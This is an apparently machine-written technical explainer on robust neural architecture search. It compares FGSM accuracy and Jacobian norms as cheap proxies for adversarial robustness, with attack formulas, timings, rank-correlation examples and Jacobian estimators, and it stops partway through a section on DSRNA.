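# FGSM accuracy and Jacobian norms as objectives in robust architecture search

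## Architecture search, adversarial attacks and rank agreement

Robust architecture search is the automatic search for neural network designs that keep classifying inputs correctly when an attacker alters those inputs slightly. It combines neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program compares many candidate designs, with research on adversarial robustness, which studies small, deliberate changes to an input, usually an image, that make a network give a wrong answer. This takes a lot of computation, because a search may have to score thousands of candidates and a strong attack needs many passes through the network for every image. Many searches therefore rank candidates by a proxy that is faster to compute. Two common proxies are accuracy under a one-step attack called FGSM and the Jacobian norm, which measures how strongly the network's outputs react to small changes in its input.

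### How an architecture search works

A network's architecture specifies which operations it applies, such as convolution, pooling or passing a signal on unchanged, and how they connect. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that the operations use. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) divides architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a method of estimating performance.

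The search space is the set of architectures that the program may choose from. Common spaces hold anywhere from a few thousand architectures to more than 10²⁰. Most are cell-based: the program designs only a small block, the cell, and stacks copies of it into a full network. The strategy determines which candidates to try next. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps a population of architectures, makes random changes to them and retains the ones that score well. The score itself comes from the third part, and with it most of the cost. In the basic formulation that White and colleagues give, a search solves

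minimise over a: L_val(ŵ(a), a), where ŵ(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a).

Here a is an architecture, w is its weights, and L_train and L_val are the losses (measures of error) on training data and held-out validation data. The second half of the line takes most of the computation, because each architecture has its own best weights and finding them means training a network.

The simplest way to score a candidate architecture is to train it separately and measure it. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) notes that the computation this requires limits how many architectures a search can explore. Of two well-known searches from that period, the one using reinforcement learning took 2,000 GPU days and the one using evolution took 3,150 (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for one day).

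A supernet avoids most of this training. It is one large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network, so all the candidates share its weights (*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, 2019). The program trains the supernet once, then scores each candidate by switching on only that candidate's operations. *A^3D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022), a software platform for robust architecture search, includes a simple version. Each training step draws one architecture at random and updates only the weights that architecture uses. After training, the program draws a thousand architectures and keeps the one with the best robustness score. Because the shared weights are a compromise among many architectures, a candidate may rank differently once it has its own weights.

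The third approach does away with scoring candidates one at a time. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced the choice of one operation at each connection in the cell with a blend of all of them. Operation o enters the blend with the weight

exp(αₒ) / Σₖ exp(αₖ),

where the sum runs over all the operations available and the α values are adjustable numbers, the architecture weights. Because the blend changes smoothly with α, gradient descent can improve the architecture in the same way as it improves ordinary weights. The procedure alternates between two updates:

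1. Adjust α to lower the validation loss.
2. Adjust the ordinary weights w to lower the training loss.

DARTS trains the network for a single step after each change in α, where an exact version would retrain it fully. When the search ends, it keeps the strongest operations, discards the learned weights and trains the resulting architecture from scratch. The search took a few GPU days. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the method in this form.

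Gradient descent on α requires a search objective (the number that a search optimises or ranks by) with a useful gradient. Robust accuracy does not have one because it is a count of correct answers. Sun and colleagues therefore add a smooth term to the validation loss in their gradient-based searches, either the loss on attacked images or a Jacobian norm. Searches that score candidates one by one can use robust accuracy directly.

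### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as any valid image within a distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many pixels change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in L∞, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

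Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given ε. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness at that ε, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, and some attacks miss more than others. All four attacks below use the gradient of a loss with respect to the image, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute this gradient, and an attack that uses such access is called a white-box attack.

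**FGSM.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is the training loss, normally cross-entropy, and y is the correct class. FGSM changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other change within the L∞ budget could raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this to work, and that high input dimension makes them vulnerable. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn, so changes too small to see in any one pixel add up over thousands of pixels. The attack needs only one gradient per image, which is why it suits an architecture search.

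**PGD.** Real networks bend, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

In this formula, α is the step size (unrelated to the architecture weights of DARTS), and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. For a pixel of value 100 and a budget of 8, FGSM can only produce 92 or 108, whereas PGD with steps of 2 can move up, turn back when the gradient changes sign, and stop anywhere between. PGD-20 means 20 such steps. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations and that the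 result depends heavily on the step size, so the number of steps is only a rough guide to the attack's strength.

**CW.** Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, changed the loss. Their original attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation δ that pushes an image into a chosen class t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

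Z stands for the logits. The constant c balances the two terms, and κ sets how confident the wrong answer has to be. Evaluations at a fixed ε usually borrow only the score gap. They maximise

L_CW(x, y) = maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − zᵧ,

the highest wrong logit minus the right one, with PGD steps inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran CW in this way, and Sun and colleagues define it for their platform as a score-gap loss too. If the right class has a logit of 5 and the best wrong class 3, the loss is −2, and it turns positive exactly when the network errs. Cross-entropy has no such direct link to the decision. Its gradient also shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident, which can leave an attack with nothing to follow (one cause of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look robust). Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions and found cross-entropy the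 worst of them.

**MI-FGSM.** Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept the many steps and the usual loss but averaged over past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

The running total g is the momentum term, and μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. With μ = 0, the method reduces to plain iterative FGSM. The step size is ε divided by the number of steps, so the total perturbation cannot exceed ε. Like the original paper, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) attributes the benefit to momentum steadying the direction of the steps, which makes the resulting images fool other networks more often.

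Dong and colleagues added momentum mainly to improve this carry-over to other networks, called transfer. They built adversarial images on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. Momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. Against Inception v3, both versions succeeded every time. A search that attacks each candidate with the candidate's own gradients doesn't use transfer, so MI-FGSM is not necessarily a harder test there than PGD with the same number of steps.

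One network can have a different robust accuracy under each attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist PGD and tested it at a budget of 8 out of 255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| CW loss, 30 PGD steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Accuracy under FGSM is about ten points higher than under PGD-20, and the two strongest attacks give nearly the same accuracy. On other networks, CW is clearly the stronger of those two, so no fixed formula converts accuracy under one attack into accuracy under another.

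AutoAttack is the usual final test of robustness. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks with all settings fixed in advance, so poor tuning cannot weaken the test. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a rescaled gap between class scores and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, alters the image by random search without gradients, using up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with deterministic defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower.

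### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training minimises the loss on clean images, which doesn't prepare a network for attack. A small network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way on the MNIST handwritten digits correctly classified 99.2% of clean test images, but only 6.4% after FGSM altered them with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues it solves

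minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. With PGD as the inner attack, the same MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD test that they ran on it. Clean accuracy can suffer: their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

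Adversarial training is also slow. Liu and Jin (2021), in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, put PGD-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at about 80 hours. At that rate, training a thousand candidates one after another would take roughly nine years. Training on FGSM images is much faster but less dependable. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets the network overfitted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD, though at small budgets FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against.

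Searches differ in how they train and evaluate candidates. In *NERO-Net*, an evolutionary search, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) give every candidate standard training, score it under FGSM, and adversarially train only the winning architecture. They want to isolate what the architecture contributes, and they expect that a stronger attack would reduce nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving evolution nothing to select on. Liu and Jin left CW out of their search for a similar reason, and because of the computation it requires. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, use seven-step PGD adversarial training on the candidates in their evolutionary and random searches.

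So any claim that FGSM and PGD rank architectures alike has to include the type of training. With standard training, PGD accuracies may cluster just above zero, where a difference of a few test images can reverse the ranking of two candidates. Adversarial training spreads the accuracies out and may also favour different architectures.

### Comparing two rankings

An architecture search keeps the candidate with the best score, so only the ranking of candidates affects the result. If FGSM accuracy were exactly ten points higher than PGD-20 accuracy for every candidate, a search using either measure would return the same architecture. Errors that vary between candidates do harm because they can change the ranking.

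Suppose that five invented architectures have the following accuracies under PGD-20 and under two cheap proxies, X and Y.

| Architecture | PGD-20 | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| B | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| C | 47% | 56% | 56% |
| D | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| E | 38% | 46% | 47% |

Both proxies are too high throughout. Proxy X also swaps the best two architectures, and proxy Y swaps the worst two.

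Spearman's ρ compares the rank of each candidate in the two orders. With n candidates, no ties, and d the difference between a candidate's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and around 0 for unrelated orders. For proxy X, only A and B are out of place, each by one position, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Proxy Y has the same Σd² and ρ.

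Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five candidates make ten pairs, and each proxy orders nine of them correctly, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for both. Because τ and ρ have different scales, a τ of 0.8 in one paper is no worse than a ρ of 0.9 in another.

X and Y have the same ρ and the same τ, but a search guided by Y returns A, the correct choice, while a search guided by X returns B. B's robust accuracy is two points lower than A's. If B's PGD-20 accuracy were 48%, the gap would be four points, but ρ and τ would not change because they depend only on rank order.

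Precision at K (P@K) is the share of the proxy's best K candidates that are also among the best K under the stronger attack.

| Measure | Proxy X (swap at the top) | Proxy Y (swap at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P@1 | 0 | 1 |
| P@2 | 1 | 1 |
| P@4 | 1 | 0.75 |

P@1 shows that the top-ranked candidate is wrong. P@2 does not, because A and B are both in the top two in either order, and P@4 even makes X look like the better proxy. The useful K is therefore the number of candidates that a search will go on to test properly. The score expected from a random order also depends on K and the number of candidates. With five candidates, the expected P@4 is 0.8, whereas with a thousand, the expected P@10 is only 0.01.

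In a larger search, the rank correlation can be higher even though the error is worse. Suppose a proxy ranks a thousand candidates perfectly, except that it moves the 100th-best to the top, so the search returns that architecture. One candidate is then 99 places off and 99 others are each one place off, so Σd² = 9,900, ρ is 0.9999 and P@10 is 0.9.

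## FGSM accuracy as a search objective

FGSM finds the worst permitted change if the loss increases linearly from the original image to the edge of the perturbation budget. Ranking candidates by FGSM accuracy assumes that the loss is nearly linear for all of them, or that it deviates from linearity to a similar degree in each.

### When one step is the worst case

Let g be the gradient of the loss at image x, and suppose that the loss is exactly linear within the budget. A perturbation δ then changes it to

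L(x + δ, y) = L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,

where i runs over the pixel values. The attacker wants the largest possible sum, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. No term affects any other, so the attacker can maximise them separately. The largest value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which occurs at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Making that choice for every pixel gives the FGSM perturbation, and the loss rises by

ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

With three pixels, g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the loss rises by 0.08. The perturbation is still the best one after the pixels are clipped to their valid range, because each pixel still moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. For an L2 budget, the best perturbation is a step of length ε along g.

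FGSM is also exact for some curved losses. Goodfellow and colleagues give the example of logistic regression with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(w · x + b). The loss always falls as m rises, and m is linear in x, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers m most. FGSM finds this perturbation, which lowers m by ε‖w‖₁. Their model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

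With more than two classes, FGSM can miss the worst-case perturbation even for a linear classifier. The gradient of cross-entropy blends the directions that favour each wrong class, but the strongest attack may target only one. Deep networks add curvature, which contributes the second-order term ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ to the loss, where H holds the second derivatives. FGSM ignores this term. Doubling ε doubles the linear term but quadruples the second-order one, so FGSM tends to be closer to the worst case at small budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so FGSM tests only one of the 2³⁰⁷² corners of the box of permitted images.

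FGSM accuracy therefore usually overestimates robust accuracy, by an amount that varies between candidates. The curvature of the loss depends on the architecture, so the overestimate can be larger for a candidate whose loss curves sharply near the test images than for one whose loss is nearly linear there.

### Where the score enters a search

An evolutionary search can use FGSM accuracy as part of its fitness, the number that decides which candidates survive. In NERO-Net, Valentim and colleagues train each candidate on 43,000 CIFAR-10 images, for 10 minutes by default and 30 at most. They then attack it with FGSM at ε = 8/255 on images from a separate set of 3,500. The fitness combines clean accuracy C with A, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct after the attack:

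F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A).

Setting β to 4 gives clean accuracy (C) much more weight than FGSM accuracy (A). A candidate with C = 90% and A = 20% scores 0.746, and one with C = 80% and A = 40% scores 0.756, so doubling FGSM accuracy barely makes up for losing ten points of clean accuracy. At the start of a run, fitness is clean accuracy alone, until the population's average reaches 80%.

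Valentim and colleagues also had to penalise any candidate that assigns more than 90% of images to one class. A covers only images that the network classifies correctly, so a network that labels every image "cat" would score well despite being right on only about a tenth of them, because attacks hardly ever change its output. Even without such cases, they found that small changes to an architecture had less predictable effects on FGSM accuracy than on clean accuracy, which makes FGSM accuracy harder to optimise with an evolutionary search.

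Other evolutionary searches use different scores. Liu and Jin combine FGSM with other attacks in one robustness objective. *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adds clean accuracy to accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial images. This takes even less compute, since classifying ready-made images requires no gradients, but the images are not tailored to each candidate's weaknesses. Valentim and colleagues consider such scores inadequate for that reason.

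In a supernet search, the candidates need no training of their own, so the attack makes up most of the cost of scoring them. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, trained eight supernets of different widths on PGD-7 images. They score a candidate as follows:

1. Switch on the candidate's operations in each supernet.
2. Recompute the normalisation statistics (averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals) on ten batches of validation images, because the supernet's own statistics do not fit any single candidate.
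3. Average the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack.
4. Fit a curve to the scores from the different widths and read off the expected score at the size they want to deploy.

Two kinds of search used this procedure. The evolutionary search attacked candidates with PGD-7. The other attacked 600 candidates with FGSM, 200 of them chosen at random and 400 by a small network that predicts scores from the architecture alone.

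Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, trained a single supernet with PGD-7 and scored candidates with FGSM on a fifth of the validation images. To offset the noise from this small sample, they trained a second model to predict a candidate's score on the full validation set and used its prediction as an additional search objective.

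In a differentiable search, the loss on FGSM images takes the place of the accuracy. Sun and colleagues choose the architecture weights α to minimise

L(w, α; D_val) + γ · L(w, α; D_adv),

where D_val is the set of validation images, D_adv is the same set after the attack, and γ sets how much robustness counts. They use γ = 1. Apart from a constant factor, this has the same form as the training loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used, an equal mix of clean loss and FGSM loss, but Goodfellow and colleagues minimised it over a network's ordinary weights.

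The gradient of this objective does not capture how α affects the attack. Changing α changes the gradient that FGSM follows and so can change the attacked image, but FGSM uses only the sign of that gradient, and the sign function has zero derivative everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that gradient descent on an FGSM loss therefore does not account for how the attack changes with the weights, and the same holds for α. If FGSM found the true worst case, the gradient would still be correct without this effect. When it does not, an update can lower the loss at the point FGSM tests without lowering it at a worse point nearby.

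Some searches use FGSM without making it the search objective. In *Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search*, Yue, Lin and colleagues (2020) train the shared weights on FGSM images with a random starting point, but choose the architecture by its clean validation loss and number of parameters, so robustness influences their choice only through the weights. Training can require a stronger attack than scoring. Ning and colleagues found FGSM good enough for scoring candidates in a supernet, but only if they had trained the supernet with PGD.

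### What the single step saves

The compute an attack needs depends mostly on the number of passes through the network. A forward pass computes the class scores, and a backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the image. Each attack step needs one of each, and a last forward pass checks whether the network misclassifies the finished image. An attack with k steps therefore takes k + 1 forward passes and k backward passes.

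Sun and colleagues timed attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a standard hand-designed network) and one GPU:

| Test | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time | Time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1 | 0 | 0.89 s | 0.3 |
| FGSM | 2 | 1 | 3.05 s | 1 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 7 | 12.81 s | 4.2 |
| CW, 50 steps | 51 | 50 | 73.58 s | 24 |
| MI-FGSM, 50 steps | 51 | 50 | 73.44 s | 24 |

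FGSM takes 3 passes in total, PGD-7 takes 15 and a 50-step attack takes 101. If every pass took equally long, FGSM would be 5 times as fast as PGD-7 and 34 times as fast as the 50-step attacks. The measured factors are smaller because some of the running time is fixed regardless of the number of steps, and this fixed time is a larger share of FGSM's total. Going from 7 steps to 50 adds about 61 seconds, or 1.4 seconds a step, so the single step accounts for less than half of FGSM's 3.05 seconds. On the other seven networks that Sun and colleagues timed, PGD-7 took between 3.9 and 5 times as long as FGSM, and the 50-step CW attack took between 22 and 29 times as long. CW and MI-FGSM take almost the same time, so neither CW's score-gap loss nor MI-FGSM's momentum term adds noticeable time.

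At these speeds, attacking 1,000 candidates on 5,000 images each would take about 8 hours with FGSM, 36 hours with PGD-7 and 8.5 days with a 50-step attack.

Ning and colleagues report a larger speed-up. Scoring one candidate took them 25 minutes with PGD-7 and 3 minutes with a faster procedure, roughly an eightfold difference. For the 600 candidates in their FGSM search, this reduces the total from about ten GPU days to a little over one. But the faster procedure both replaced PGD-7 with FGSM and used only the first half of the 10,000 validation images. Halving the images should roughly halve the time whatever the attack, which leaves a factor of about 4.2 for FGSM, in line with the timings from Sun and colleagues. Liu and colleagues later cited the eightfold speed-up as though it came from FGSM alone.

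A search with PGD-7 can also use fewer images. The computation needed to run FGSM on 5,000 images is enough to run PGD-7 on about 1,200. The smaller sample makes each score noisier. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 images and 1.4 with 1,200. Much of this noise cancels when all candidates are tested on the same images. The error from using FGSM in place of PGD-7 does not shrink as the sample grows. Ning and colleagues did not compare the two options, so their timings do not show that FGSM is the better use of a fixed amount of computation.

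The benefit of a faster attack also depends on how long the rest of the search takes. If NERO-Net's candidates ran as fast as the ResNet-50, attacking 3,500 images would take about 20 seconds with FGSM, a minute and a half with PGD-7 and just under nine minutes with a 50-step attack. Training a candidate takes at least ten minutes, so using PGD-7 instead of FGSM would lengthen the search only modestly. On the platform of Sun and colleagues, differentiable searches took about half as long with FGSM as with PGD, but an evolutionary search that adversarially trained every candidate was hardly any faster with FGSM.

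### When strong attacks leave no signal

Saving compute is therefore a weak reason for using FGSM in NERO-Net. A better reason is Valentim and colleagues' concern that, under a strong attack, candidates with standard training would have almost no accuracy left to compare. The results for their final architecture support this concern. After longer standard training, it kept 47.88% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.13% under PGD-20.

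An accuracy of 0.13% amounts to four or five images out of 3,500, too few to rank candidates by. The fitness formula would make this worse, because when A is close to zero, F is approximately (1 + β²) · A, which doesn't include clean accuracy. With A = 0.1%, a candidate with 90% clean accuracy and one with 80% both score about 0.017, so the search would be selecting only on a handful of images.

This is a good argument against using PGD-20 at 8/255 as a fitness function for networks with standard training, but a weaker argument for using FGSM. If every candidate has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, FGSM has hardly any ranking to approximate at that budget. FGSM still spreads the candidates out, but we can't tell from near-zero PGD-20 accuracy whether the spread reflects robustness to smaller perturbations or only differences in how badly a single-step attack fails.

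At a smaller budget, a strong attack can again distinguish between architectures. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small networks with standard training, at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the best architecture kept 58.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Under 100 steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, the best kept 54.02%. Architectures that the same researchers found by searching for high clean accuracy averaged only about 41% and 18%, and gaps of 18 and 36 points are ample for selection.

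Sun and colleagues' comparison of 16 architectures at ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255) supports the same conclusion. Clean accuracies of 88% to 94% suggest that these networks also had standard training, yet their accuracies under PGD-7 ranged from 25.6% to 53.0%.

If the attack budget ε is too small, the attack changes very few predictions and the ranking is close to the one by clean accuracy; if ε is too large, every candidate fails. A pilot run on a few dozen candidates would show which values of ε spread the accuracies out. The resulting ranking holds for the smaller budget and may not predict which architecture will be best at 8/255 after adversarial training, but a ranking by FGSM accuracy at 8/255 may not predict this either.

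Another remedy is to replace the fixed ε with a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and to score each candidate by the median size of that perturbation over all images. Suppose two networks both have zero accuracy at 8/255, but one typically fails at 0.5/255 and the other at 1/255. Their scores would still differ by a factor of two.

Ning and colleagues scored 200 random architectures with five distance measures, counting an image that the network already misclassified as distance zero. The scores agreed less well with FGSM and PGD rewards than those rewards agreed with each other. Because they trained their supernet adversarially, the experiment does not test distance measures on networks where the FGSM signal has disappeared. The CW version was so slow that they ran it on only 500 images, a twentieth of the validation set.

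The linear approximation gives a much cheaper distance. Let m be the gap between the logit of the right class and the highest wrong logit. In a linear model, a budget of ε can reduce this gap by at most ε‖∇ₓm‖₁, so the network first errs at

ε = m / ‖∇ₓm‖₁.

A gap of 2 divided by a gradient norm of 400 gives an estimated distance of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Like FGSM, the estimate takes one gradient per image, and it still separates networks that would all fail at 8/255. It is also unreliable in the same way as FGSM when the loss is curved, because the nearest adversarial example can be much closer than the distance estimated from the gradient at x.

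## Jacobian norms and curvature as search objectives

A Jacobian norm measures how steeply a network's outputs change around a clean image, and computing it does not require an attacked image. It relies on the same linear approximation as FGSM. Unlike a Jacobian norm, FGSM accuracy also depends on how far each image is from the decision boundary.

### From the Jacobian to a limit on the outputs

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, define the input-output Jacobian as the matrix J with entries

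Jₖᵢ = ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ,

where zₖ is the logit for class k and xᵢ is the i-th input value. Row k, written Jₖ, is the gradient of one logit with respect to the image. For a CIFAR-10 network, J has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. A perturbation δ changes logit k by

zₖ(x + δ) − zₖ(x) ≈ Σᵢ Jₖᵢδᵢ,

with an error of second order in δ. Hölder's inequality limits the sum:

|Σᵢ Jₖᵢδᵢ| ≤ ‖Jₖ‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

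For an L2 budget, p = 2 gives q = 2, so the relevant size of a row is its Euclidean length. For an L∞ budget, p = ∞ gives q = 1, so the relevant size is the sum of the absolute values in the row. In each case, some perturbation reaches the limit. For L∞, that perturbation is δᵢ = ε · sign(Jₖᵢ), which is the FGSM step with a logit in place of the loss.

The same pairing holds for the whole matrix. Under an L2 budget, the vector of logits moves by at most ε‖J‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Under an L∞ budget, the absolute changes in the logits add up to at most ε‖J‖₁,₁, where ‖J‖₁,₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

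‖J‖_F and ‖J‖₁,₁ can rank networks differently. The Jacobian rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 2, so an L∞ attack can move the logit for the second row twice as far. Hoffman and colleagues note that ‖J‖₁,₁ lies between ‖J‖_F and ‖J‖_F times the square root of the number of entries in J. For CIFAR-10, that square root is about 175.

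Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, extend the argument from logits to the loss. For cross-entropy, their results limit the linear approximation of the attacked loss to

L(x, y) + ε‖J‖₁,₁ under an L∞ budget, and
L(x, y) + ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F² under an L2 budget.

Curvature can raise the true loss under attack above either limit. The limits can also be far too high, so Wu and Li multiply the Jacobian term by an adjustable factor when they train with it.

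### The connection to FGSM

FGSM raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For cross-entropy, the chain rule gives

g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) Jₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of J. Every weight lies between −1 and 1, so ‖g‖₁ cannot exceed ‖J‖₁,₁, and FGSM's first-order gain cannot exceed ε‖J‖₁,₁. If this norm is small, FGSM can raise the loss only slightly as long as the loss is nearly linear, but both scores can be wrong if the loss curves sharply within the budget.

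The loss gradient and the Jacobian can also differ greatly in size because of the weights pₖ − yₖ. When a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the weight on that class is −0.01 and the other weights add up to 0.01. Wu and Li point out that the loss gradient is then small even if the Jacobian is large. FGSM uses only the sign of g, so its step stays the same size. A search that scored candidates by ‖g‖ alone would reward confidence on correctly classified images.

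### Estimating the Frobenius norm with random projections

A backward pass returns the gradient of a single number, so an exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class. That is 10 passes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues estimate the squared Frobenius norm with far fewer:

1. Run the image through the network to get its C logits, z.
2. Draw C random numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by their Euclidean length. This gives a random direction v of length 1.
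3. Compute the single number v · z and take its gradient with respect to the image. The result is vJ, a random mixture of the rows of J.
4. Square the length of vJ and multiply by C.
5. Average over images, and over several directions if more precision is necessary.

The average is correct because each vₖ² averages 1/C and the products of different components average zero, so the squared length of vJ averages ‖J‖_F²/C. Suppose J has two perpendicular rows of lengths 3 and 1, so ‖J‖_F² = 9 + 1 = 10. The direction v = (0.6, 0.8) gives an estimate of 2 × (0.36 × 9 + 0.64 × 1) = 7.76, and v = (0.8, −0.6) gives 12.24. The two estimates average exactly 10 because the directions are perpendicular.

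An estimate from one image and one direction can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues show that its variance, divided by the square of the true value, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2), where C is the number of classes. With ten classes this bound is 1.5, so the standard error can reach 122% of the true value. Averaging over 100 images with similar norms reduces it to about 12%, and averaging over 5,000 reduces it to below 2%. A search that scores each candidate on thousands of images therefore needs only one direction per image.

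Hoffman and colleagues developed the estimator for training, where they add the squared norm to the loss as a penalty. On MNIST, using one random direction per image and batches of 100 images gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact computation. With the penalty, training took 1.3 times as long on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, had used random projection earlier and also found no loss of accuracy. In their tests, penalising the Jacobian of the logits worked somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities.

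*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a second version that draws the random vector u in image space and computes Ju, the change in the logits along u, during a forward pass. If u has standard normal entries, the squared length of Ju averages ‖J‖_F² with no extra factor.

Both versions of the estimator rely on squares, so neither works for the entrywise norm ‖J‖₁,₁. Hoffman and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm for this reason. A search for L∞ robustness that uses the estimator therefore minimises the norm that matches L2 attacks. Sun and colleagues' platform has this mismatch, because its Jacobian objective is the squared Frobenius norm but the resulting architectures are tested mainly against L∞ attacks.

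### Jacobian and certified bounds in DSRNA

Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, put a Jacobian bound into the differentiable search that DARTS introduced. They start from the average absolute change in a network's outputs when an image moves by at most ε. The linear approximation and Hölder's inequality limit this change to

B = (ε/C) Σₖ ‖Jₖ‖_q,

averaged over the images. The search then chooses the architecture weights α to minimise

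L(w*(α), α; D_val) + γ · B(w*(α), α; D_val),

where w*(α) stands for the ordinary weights that minimise the loss on clean training images. Hosseini and colleagues set γ to 0.01. The updates to α and w follow DARTS.

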